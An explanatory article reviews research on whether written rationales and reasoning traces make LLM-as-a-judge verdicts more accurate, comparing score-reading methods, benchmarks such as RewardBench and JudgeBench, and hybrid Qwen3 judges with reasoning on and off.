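# Whether longer model-written rationales make automated evaluations more accurate

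## What it means for a rationale to improve a judgement

People are too slow and too expensive to read every answer a language model gives, so developers use other language models to grade the answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge takes a question and one or more answers and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice of the better answer. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, to pick the best of several answers, and as the reward signal when they train a new model. Some judges also write a rationale, which here means any text about the decision, from a short critique that the user sees to the long and often hidden reasoning trace that a reasoning model generates before it answers.

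A school arithmetic problem illustrates how writing a rationale might improve a judgement. Tim replaces a cable package that costs $60 a month with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34 a month. One model-written solution overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and arrived at $42. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) tested two judges on this solution. The judge that outputs only a number put the probability that the solution was correct at 0.999. The judge that writes a critique first checked each step, calculated $16 for the bundle, marked that step as wrong and ended with "No", giving the solution a score of 0.0015.

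The cable bill example cannot show whether writing of this kind makes verdicts more accurate in general, or whether more of it helps further. The two judges were trained differently, and the writing judge also used far more computation, because its score of 0.0015 is an average over many critiques (32 by default in the experiments). On a harder problem, about the equation of a line, the number-only judge gave a wrong solution 0.827 and the writing judge gave it an average of 0.438, only slightly on the right side of one half.

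Broader studies also disagree. Chiang and Lee (2023) found in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* that ChatGPT's ratings were consistently closer to human ratings when it was asked to explain them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that reasoning brought large gains when the judge checked mathematics or code, but small gains or losses on safety and knowledge questions. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared different things and measured them against different standards.

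### Judges that score and judges that write

A pointwise judge scores one answer on its own, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of model judges, describes the drawbacks of each method. Pointwise scores may not reflect subtle differences between answers, and they shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of models. It is also subject to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, it made the same choice only 65% of the time. A common remedy is to judge every pair twice, with the order swapped.

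The other division concerns how the verdict comes out of the model. A scalar reward model outputs one number for quality and no text. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe: take a language model, replace the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number r, and train the result on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. If the two answers receive r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

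exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

and training adjusts the model so that the answers people chose get a high probability.

A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and gives its verdict as text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a model semi-scalar if it writes a critique and also outputs a separate number. A scalar model returns the same number each time it sees the same answer, whereas a generative judge can write several different critiques of that answer, and their scores can be averaged.

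A generative judge need not write an explanation. The simplest judge in *Generative Verifiers* answers the question "Is the answer correct?" with a single word, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". So an experiment that compares a scalar model with one that writes critiques changes both the form of the output and the presence of a rationale. The one-word judge is a better control than the scalar model for measuring the effect of the rationale.

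### Text before the verdict and text after it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. If a judge gives its verdict on an answer y to a question x immediately, it draws the verdict from p(verdict | x, y). If it writes a rationale v first, it draws the verdict from p(verdict | x, y, v), so a different rationale may lead to a different verdict. A rationale written after the verdict cannot affect it, though it may still be useful to a reader.

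The distinction between rationales written before a verdict and those written after it is less clear in practice. Asking for an explanation changes the prompt, so it may change the verdict even when the explanation comes afterwards. With a reasoning model, a verdict at the top of the visible reply may still follow pages of hidden reasoning. A rationale that comes first can also have no effect, since the model may give the same verdict whatever text precedes it.

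Even getting a bare verdict from a judge takes some care. A quick method is to take whichever verdict has the higher probability as the first token of the reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and that on such pairs this method returned the answer shown first. Over 924 of these pairs, swapping the order flipped the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% for the verdict the judges reached after writing. Yet accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. Always choosing the first answer is right half the time if the order is balanced, and the judges may have been close to chance on those pairs anyway, which would help explain the small change. The study also found a smaller effect in which the text after the first verdict mattered, because a judge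 opened with one letter and then reasoned its way to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs.

### Four kinds of reference label

A verdict is accurate if it matches the reference label, the answer the experimenter treats as right. The meaning of "accurate" therefore depends on where the label comes from.

When the label is a human preference, as it often is, accuracy means agreement with people. In MT-Bench, built by Zheng and colleagues, 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, two raters agreed 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with a rater 85% of the time, which left little room for a rationale to raise GPT-4's measured accuracy. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their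 own choice in 34%. If a rationale helps a judge catch an error the raters missed, the judge is therefore marked wrong unless someone asks the raters to reconsider.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection of human preferences, with 40,476 samples across general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Three to five people compared the two answers in each sample and each wrote a sentence or two of justification, so researchers can compare both a judge's verdicts and its reasons with human ones. Agreement between raters is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), partly because the team kept only the three closest ratings for each sample and discarded samples where even those three lay far apart. The remaining samples therefore lean towards less contested cases.

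A judgement can also be tested against a checkable fact. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that crowdsourced raters become less reliable as questions get harder, because they start to favour the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. It has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so style is little help in telling them apart. Another 270 pairs come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge is accurate here if it picks the correct answer, however that answer reads. Even these labels can be wrong, since automatic checkers rejected some correct solutions because of their formatting, and Tan and colleagues had to filter those out with a second model. A checker that looks only at the final answer will also pass a solution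 that reached it by bad reasoning, and a judge whose rationale objects to that reasoning may be marked wrong.

JudgeBench shows each judge every pair of responses in both orders and gives no credit if the verdicts conflict. A judge that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a verdict-only prompt as no better than guessing.

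Some datasets use a stronger model's verdicts as labels. Accuracy on them measures agreement with that model, including agreement with its mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and note that GPT-4 reaches only 86% on RewardBench. A rationale could raise a judge's score on such labels by making it reason more like GPT-4, without making its judgements more correct.

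RewardBench mixes several kinds of label. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 prompts in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a judge is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher. Some labels depend on bugs in code and some on whether the model should refuse, while GPT-4 decided others. The best models now exceed 95%, which leaves hardly any room to measure improvement. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with 1,865 harder prompts, most with one right answer among four. Its labels also vary by subject. Programs check whether an answer followed precise instructions, two language models must agree on factual accuracy, and people checked the safety items. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.7% on RewardBench and 68.3% on RewardBench 2 for the same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An average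 over such a mixed benchmark can hide the fact that a rationale improves judgements on one kind of label and worsens them on another.

The label may also be a later event. For example, a judge might predict which of two research plans will work before researchers carry out both. Accuracy is then how often the judge predicts the outcome correctly. The label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but even an ideal judge would get some items wrong because the better plan sometimes fails through bad luck.

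Some experiments use no labels and instead measure whether a judge agrees with itself. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that had to give a verdict without explaining first were generally less consistent on the easier items. On the harder items, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. This is evidence about consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can be consistently wrong. A high score against labels doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful either. In a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not match how well it selects answers or trains another model.

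### Three things that "longer" mixes together

A longer rationale uses more computation, because every extra token requires another pass through the model, regardless of its content. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Qwen3-8B used about six times as many tokens with its reasoning mode on as with it off. A judge could use the same amount of computation differently, for instance by writing six short critiques and averaging their scores. Comparing the two methods with equal compute would show which is better.

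Longer rationales may also contain more information. The critique of Tim's cable bill contained a figure, 16 dollars, that the solution lacked, and the verdict followed from that figure. This information can affect a judgement separately from the computation used to write it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, each in two orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, failures fell to 6, but it often copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then put that solution into the grading prompt, failures fell to 3. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the results suggest that having a sound solution to compare against helped more than writing one out beside a misleading answer.

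Yue and colleagues report a case in which writing more made a judge less accurate. Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% on RewardBench 2 as a plain judge and 50.6% when it first wrote a list of criteria for each question. It scored 70.5% when the prompt included a fixed judging guide that another model had written in advance. The guide drew on 100 labelled examples from each subject area of the benchmark, so it contained information about the labels that Qwen3-8B could not have produced by writing more.

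Finally, a rationale can be long because the item is hard, and judges get hard items wrong more often. Suppose a judge writes 200 words on easy pairs and is right on 95% of them, and writes 800 words on hard pairs and is right on 65%. Comparing its short and long rationales would suggest that length reduces accuracy. But if a 200-word limit would have lowered its accuracy on the hard pairs to 55%, the extra words raised that accuracy by ten percentage points. Only an experiment that varies the length on the same items can show this effect, for example by changing the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers.

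### Counting the verdicts that change

The simplest fair test is to run the same judge on the same n items with and without the rationale. Most verdicts are right both times or wrong both times, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy. That difference depends on b, the number of verdicts that change from wrong to right when the rationale is added, and c, the number that change from right to wrong.

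*Reasoning Is Not Free* includes a real case of each, though its "non-reasoning" judge still writes a short explanation, so the comparison is between less text and more. On a JudgeBench mathematics item, the judge without reasoning preferred answer B for its detailed explanations, although B had miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning on, the judge applied Legendre's formula, which counts how many times a prime divides a factorial, got 7 + 1 = 8, and correctly chose A, which adds one to b. On a medical item about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork, the judge without reasoning correctly chose B. With reasoning on, it settled on a different option and wrongly chose A, which adds one to c.

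The gain in accuracy is

(b − c) / n

To see how far chance could move it, give each item +1 if the rationale corrected the verdict, −1 if it spoiled it and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average of these values, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that, with a rationale, 18 of 200 verdicts change from wrong to right and 10 change from right to wrong. The gain is 8/200, or 4 percentage points. The standard error is √(28 − 0.32)/200, or 2.6 points, and a 95% interval runs from about −1 to +9. A fair coin tossed 28 times would split 18 to 10 or more unevenly nearly one time in five. The effect is therefore unclear, although a table showing accuracy rising from 70% to 74% would look like progress. Comparing verdicts on the same items already reduces the standard error, which would be 4.5 points for two separate sets of 200 items with those accuracies.

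How many items would be enough? The usual aim is 80% power at 5% significance, meaning that a real effect of the stated size should pass the 5% test in four experiments out of five. For that, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power), so a gain of 4 points needs a standard error of about 1.43 points. If 14% of verdicts change, as in the example, the variance per item is 0.14 − 0.04² = 0.138, and

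n ≈ 0.138 / 0.0143² ≈ 680

or about 700 items in round numbers. The answer depends heavily on how many verdicts change. At 6% the experiment needs about 290 items, and at 30% nearly 1,500. To detect a gain of 2 points with 14% changing takes about 2,700, almost the whole of RewardBench.

Total scores are not enough to run this test. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, GPT-4o was right on 178 with the verdict-only prompt and on 198 with a prompt that asked for its own answer and an analysis first. So b − c is 20, but b + c is unknown. The gain of 5.7 points is significant at the 5% level only if the two prompts differed in correctness on fewer than about 105 pairs. The benchmark's mathematics section has only 56 pairs. With 14% of verdicts changing, a test on that many pairs could reliably detect only a gain of roughly 13 points or more, which would require nearly every changed verdict to be a correction.

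## A short explanation against the average of the judge's scores

In 2023, the people who built the first widely used model judges assumed that a judge should reason before it scores. Zheng and colleagues wrote default prompts for MT-Bench that told the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict. In their test on ten mathematics questions, the judge gave an explanation in every condition.

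Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, credited part of their judge's success to "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write intermediate steps before an answer. In G-Eval, though, the steps are not about the text under evaluation. The model gets the task description and the criteria and writes a general procedure: read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score from 1 to 5. The same procedure then goes into the prompt for every summary, and the prompt ends with a form that asks for scores only. The judge never writes a word about the particular summary. Taking the procedure out lowered GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings from 0.514 to 0.500 on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge ranked the summaries exactly as people did, and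 0 that the rankings were unrelated.)

Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison with ChatGPT. The generated steps helped on three of SummEval's four qualities and hurt on fluency. On a second dataset of chat replies, they made no significant difference to three qualities and lowered the correlation on the fourth. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, since the steps often just paraphrased the criteria already in the prompt. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) also tested G-Eval's steps on SummEval and found an average correlation of 0.523 both with and without them.

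Asking ChatGPT to explain its rating of the particular text worked much better. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.344 when the prompt required only a score, 0.557 when it asked for a score and then an explanation, and 0.635 when it asked for an analysis and then a score. An explanation given after the score comes too late to affect it, so nearly three quarters of the gain from 0.344 to 0.635 came from the change of prompt alone. A prompt that left the form of the reply open reached 0.460, although ChatGPT mostly answered with a single number. On relevance, scoring first did better than analysing first (0.509 against 0.444). Chiang and Lee suggest that models about to explain a rating tend to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones.

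### The most likely score and the mean score

G-Eval's other idea was to use more of the judge's output than the score it prints. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible score. Liu, Iter and colleagues had noticed that one digit often dominates, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and that judges give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many texts therefore get the same score. Their remedy was to weight each score sᵢ by its probability and add up the results:

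score = Σ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ

The average here is the mean of the judge's score distribution. Using it with GPT-3.5 raised the average correlation on SummEval from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they were estimated from the frequencies of 20 sampled scores, and the gain was smaller (0.502 to 0.514).

Suppose a judge gives output A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. It gives output B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The means are

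A: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4
B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2

and A wins clearly. If we drew one score for each output at random, A would come out ahead 64% of the time, the two would tie 36% of the time, and B would never win. The judge had a clear preference that its most likely scores concealed. *TrustJudge* (2025) names this loss as a main source of inconsistency between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons.

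The most likely score is the best guess when the aim is to match the exact label as often as possible, regardless of how far off the misses are. The mean minimises the expected squared error, so it suits a scale on which mistaking a 5 for a 1 is worse than mistaking it for a 4.

### Four judges with and without an explanation

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, varied both whether the judge explained its verdict and how its score was read. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically for evaluation. In separate settings, each judge scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored both answers of a pair in one prompt, or named the better answer. The prompt either asked for a brief explanation before the verdict or did not. The test items came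 from RewardBench and from the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous. A correct preference earned one point and a tie half a point.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, when the judges scored one answer at a time.

| Judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Most likely score, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
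| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the explanation improved results by an average of 1.4 points with the most likely score and 6.5 points with the mean. Across both scoring settings, the mean without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons (four judges, two settings, and five test sets, counting RewardBench's four categories separately). These comparisons share items and judges, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments. The overall result also depends heavily on the small models. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, the explanation did better in three of five comparisons.

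Most of the mean's advantage over the most likely score comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. A tie counts as half correct, while the mean was higher for the better answer on 69% of those pairs. That adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 points, which is nearly the whole gap between the most likely score's accuracy (72.2%) and the mean's (79.3%). With an explanation, 27% of pairs tied and the mean was right on 60% of them, a gain of only 2.7 points. Llama's probabilities therefore held less information about which answer was better after it wrote an explanation. Without an explanation, moving from the nine-point scale to a 1-to-99 scale left the most likely score's accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.0%.

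Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call sharpening. Before a judge writes an explanation, it may give substantial probability to both 7 and 8. Once it has written that the answer is "thorough but slightly repetitive", say, the score has to fit that sentence, and other scores become unlikely. In the example above, the most likely explanations of A and B might each lead to a 7 with near certainty, so the mean scores would barely differ. The measurements agree with this account on the narrowing of the distribution. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of Llama's score distribution on RewardBench averaged 0.060 with an explanation and 0.101 without, or about 0.5 and 0.8 of a point on the nine-point scale.

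But narrowing can't be the whole reason. GPT-4o's spread shrank even more, from 0.103 to 0.039, yet explaining its scores lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Presumably its explanations led to the right score often enough to make up for the lost information, unlike the small models' explanations. A technical difference may also have hurt the small models. When they gave no explanation, the experimenters began the reply for them so that the next token had to be the score. When they did explain, the score had to be extracted from free text, and a reply with no recognisable score was counted as a 1, the minimum. With an explanation, Mistral-7B got only 54.5% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs when it scored one answer at a time, but 89.2% when it scored both together. Misread scores could produce such a gap, but it is unclear how often they occurred.

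The kind of explanation matters too. Llama's largest loss was in RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code, where its accuracy was 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without. The prompt asked for a short explanation that considered qualities such as helpfulness, depth and level of detail. It didn't ask the judge to work the problem out, so the result needn't contradict the cable bill example, in which writing out the steps exposed the error. A judge can write a sentence or two of general assessment and commit itself to a score without checking anything.

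### When small judges needed the explanation

The result reversed when the judges had to choose the better of two answers. Without an explanation, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench and Mistral's from 63.9% to 59.1%, while Prometheus's fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that comparing two answers is harder than scoring one, so the reasoning helps a weak judge more than the lost spread hurts it.

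The Prometheus figure needs some caution. Guessing would give 50%, so a judge at 33.4% prefers the wrong answer more often than not, which a lack of reasoning alone would not explain. Judges like Prometheus are usually trained to write feedback before a verdict, so leaving the feedback out may have put it in an unfamiliar situation. The smaller declines of Llama and Mistral are better evidence that small judges benefit from an explanation here.

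Some judges may not need a written explanation. Prometheus reached 80.9% accuracy on MT-Bench without one when it scored both answers in the same prompt instead of naming a winner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two scores act as an intermediate step. They also had GPT-4o rank longer lists of answers, either directly or after writing out a preference for every pair. Direct ranking was more accurate on all three datasets, for example 86.8% against 83.7% on MT-Bench.

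Dropping the explanation raised GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench from 88.6% to 90.5% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 87.3% to 85.9%. On both benchmarks, its confidence matched human opinion better without an explanation. On MT-Bench, the mean squared difference between GPT-4o's degree of preference and the average human vote was 0.101 without an explanation and 0.136 with one. Explaining its verdicts there made GPT-4o slightly more accurate, but it was also too sure of them. That might be acceptable for finding out which answer won, but probably not for uses that depend on the size of the preference, such as sending doubtful cases to a person.

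### Averaging over several explanations

One could object that Wang and colleagues tested explanations unfairly. They had each judge write one explanation, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then read the score probabilities. If the problem is that the judge commits to one line of reasoning, averaging the scores from several explanations might help. They mention this possibility among their study's limitations but did not test it.

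The mathematics supports the reply up to a point. Let s be the score and v the explanation. The spread of scores over all the explanations a judge might write has two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | v)] + Var(E[s | v])

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after a particular explanation, and the second is the variation between explanations. Reading the probabilities after a single explanation captures only the first. Sampling several explanations also captures the second. In the example, suppose that 60% of the explanations of A end in a 7 and 40% in an 8, while for B, 60% end in a 7 and 40% in a 5. With one sampled explanation of each output, the scores tie 36% of the time. With five of each, the averages tie only if all ten scores are 7, which happens with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average over explanations may still differ from the distribution the judge would have given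 without any, and only an experiment can show whether it is better or worse.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) comes closest to making this comparison. GPT-4o graded answers from BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark of nine kinds of open-ended task with handwritten criteria for each item. It gave either a score alone or feedback followed by a score. The researchers compared a single score, produced without random sampling, with the mean of five sampled scores. They also tried removing the criteria, the reference answer or both from the prompt. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores.

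| Prompt includes | One score, with explanation | One score, without | Mean of five, with explanation | Mean of five, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and model answer | 0.635 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.664 |
| Criteria only | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Model answer only | 0.571 | 0.507 | 0.591 | 0.570 |
| Neither | 0.466 | 0.378 | 0.487 | 0.422 |

When the prompt included the criteria, averaging helped and the explanation made practically no difference. Without the criteria, the explanation helped, perhaps because the judge used it to work out what a good answer would need. In that case, averaging improved the scores given without an explanation more than those given with one (by 0.044 against 0.021 in the last row), but closed only part of the gap between them. The larger gain is what one would expect if scores given without an explanation carry more unused information.

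The same experiment suggests that losing spread is not always harmful. Without the criteria, GPT-4o's five scores for an answer agreed more closely when each followed its own explanation (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.909, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when it gave bare scores (0.818). Sampling new explanations therefore did not restore all the variety of the bare scores, yet the explained scores were closer to human ones. Some of the spread in bare scores reflects useful doubt about the answer, but some seems to come from confusion about what the score should measure.

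Results from older and smaller judges also give the reply some support. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 samples for every rating, with or without an explanation, and still found gains from explaining. When they lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, the correlation for bare scores with G-Eval's steps in the prompt fell sharply, while the correlation for explained scores hardly changed. At a low temperature nearly every sample is the most likely score, so the drop suggests that much of the bare scores' accuracy had come from the variety among samples. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found that a majority vote over three runs was more accurate than one run, and that switching off random sampling lowered accuracy. Chain-of-thought prompting did not improve agreement with people.

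Training can help a judge benefit from both an explanation and a mean score, even without repeated sampling. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, trained Mistral-7B on about 100,000 examples with feedback and scores from GPT-4. Averaged over four test sets, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.488 for a judge that printed only a score and 0.557 for one that explained first. A judge trained to make its mean score accurate reached 0.623 without an explanation and 0.650 when it wrote a single explanation first. Using the mean raised the correlation more than explaining did, but the best judge did both. In its final round of training, that judge learned from explanations written by an earlier version of itself. When it learned only from GPT-4's explanations, the correlation was 0.094 lower, below that of the judge that used the mean without explaining.

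The reply is partly right. Averaging lets a score given with an explanation catch up with one given without, and an explanation can help when the criteria are missing or the judge has been trained to write one. Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which is to sample many explanations from Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench and see whether accuracy rises from 72.7% to 79.3%. That test would also have to account for the computation the extra explanations take.

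### Newer judges

The models in these experiments, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, date from 2024 or earlier. Developers now have far stronger judges, many of which reason at length by default. No one appears to have fully repeated Wang and colleagues' comparison on current judges, but several studies from 2026 bear on parts of it.

The mean has kept its advantage on newer small models. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, on tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and translation. In most of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset where both could be compared, the mean agreed with human ratings better than the most likely score did. The best rating scale varied much more, with each of five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, coming first in at least one combination. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) likewise uses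 the probability of "yes" as its baseline, because a single sampled verdict keeps only one bit of the distribution and produces many ties.

Other findings suggest that the mean may help less with some recent judges. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) had three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash score conversations repeatedly with a prompt from Khan Academy. The repeated scores agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.886 and 0.969, so combining them could change little. Long reasoning did not cause the GPT models' narrow distributions, because those models ran with reasoning switched off. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes a different problem in judges of research-level mathematics. Qwen3 judges scored most solutions near 10 on a ten-point scale, while GPT-OSS judges used much more of the range. This finding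 concerns the spread of scores across solutions rather than a judge's uncertainty about one solution, but a judge that gives almost everything a 10 will produce many ties whether or not it writes an explanation.

Another obstacle is that commercial services may reveal probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. In Wang and colleagues' 99-point experiment on RewardBench, those tokens covered 88% of GPT-4o's probability without an explanation and more than 99% with one, so the cap cut off more of the distribution without an explanation, when the distribution was widest. In the Khan Academy study, researchers could change the GPT models' temperature only with reasoning effort set to "none", which makes it harder to apply the 2023 sampling methods to a judge that reasons.

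## The same judge with its reasoning switched on and off

The explanations in the experiments above are mostly a few sentences long, while a reasoning model may write pages before it gives a verdict. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is an imperfect way to measure what those pages add, because the two usually differ in more than the reasoning trace. In one such comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right verdict 67.3% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes a trace, did so 79.9% of the time. DeepSeek had trained the second model on the output of a larger reasoning model, so the 12.6-point gain may come as much from that training as from the trace.

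Hybrid models remove most of this difficulty. A hybrid model such as Alibaba's Qwen3 has a single set of weights and a switch in its prompt template that controls whether it writes a reasoning trace before its reply. Researchers can have one judge grade the same items in both modes and count the verdicts that change. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.9% with reasoning on, less than half the gain of the Llama pair.

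Some differences remain. Alibaba recommends different sampling settings for the two modes, and a judge may still write a short explanation when its reasoning is off.

### Small judges on RewardBench

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the four categories of RewardBench. The prompts were the same with reasoning off and on, and each model judged every pair of answers in both orders, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent with reasoning off and then on.

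| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

With reasoning switched on, all three judges gained about 20 points on mathematics and code. The two larger ones also gained 14 and 19 points on difficult chat, where the worse answer often reads well but breaks an instruction or answers a slightly different question. A judge can catch such an answer by checking it against each part of the request, much as it would check a calculation. The smallest judge stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety with reasoning on or off, so reasoning did not make up for its weakness in those categories.

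The gains on safety were small. For the 4B judge, reasoning corrected 6.2% of the verdicts and made 2.7% wrong that had been right, a net gain of about 3.5 points. The category has 740 items, so the standard error is no more than about 1.1 points and the gain is probably real. On difficult chat, reasoning corrected 22.5% of the same judge's verdicts and made 4.0% wrong.

Adding a rubric to the prompt improved safety judgments much more than reasoning did. With a rubric and reasoning off, the 4B judge reached 95.3% and the 1.7B judge 84.5%. Jayarao and colleagues point out that judging safety means applying a policy, and the rubric states that policy. A judge can't work out by reasoning which policy the labellers had in mind. The rubric also came close to giving away the label. The researchers wrote a separate one for each subset of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests stated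 that the correct behaviour was to refuse.

For mathematics and code, none of the alternatives raised accuracy as much as the reasoning trace. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 77.1% to 85.7%, and combining three judgements made without a trace raised it to 77.8%. The pattern also held on a sample from a translated version of the benchmark, covering 23 language settings. There, reasoning raised the 4B judge's accuracy on mathematics and code from 73.3% to 93.6% and left its accuracy on ordinary chat at about 94%.

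Jayarao and colleagues report that the 4B judge used 2.45 times as much computation on mathematics and code with reasoning as without it, but that figure includes reading the prompt, which takes nearly the same computation in both modes. The computation for generated text alone rose about sevenfold. Zhang and colleagues counted generated tokens and found that the judge produced about 6 times as many with reasoning for Qwen3-4B and 19 times as many for Qwen3-1.7B.

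### Where reasoning stops helping

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. With reasoning on, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one, and by the 5.7 points already mentioned for the largest. They used the same sampling temperature in both modes but changed the prompt slightly, asking for a "short explanation" with reasoning off and "an explanation" with it on. Jayarao and colleagues used identical prompts but slightly different temperatures. Since both teams found large gains on mathematics and code, neither the prompt change nor the temperature change is likely to explain those gains.

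The overall figures depend on each benchmark's mix of questions. Nearly half of RewardBench is mathematics or code. Mathematics makes up about a tenth of RewardBench 2, and half of JudgeBench is college-level knowledge questions in subjects such as physics and law. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and code, with little extra computation for the size of the gains, but only small gains or losses on safety and knowledge questions.

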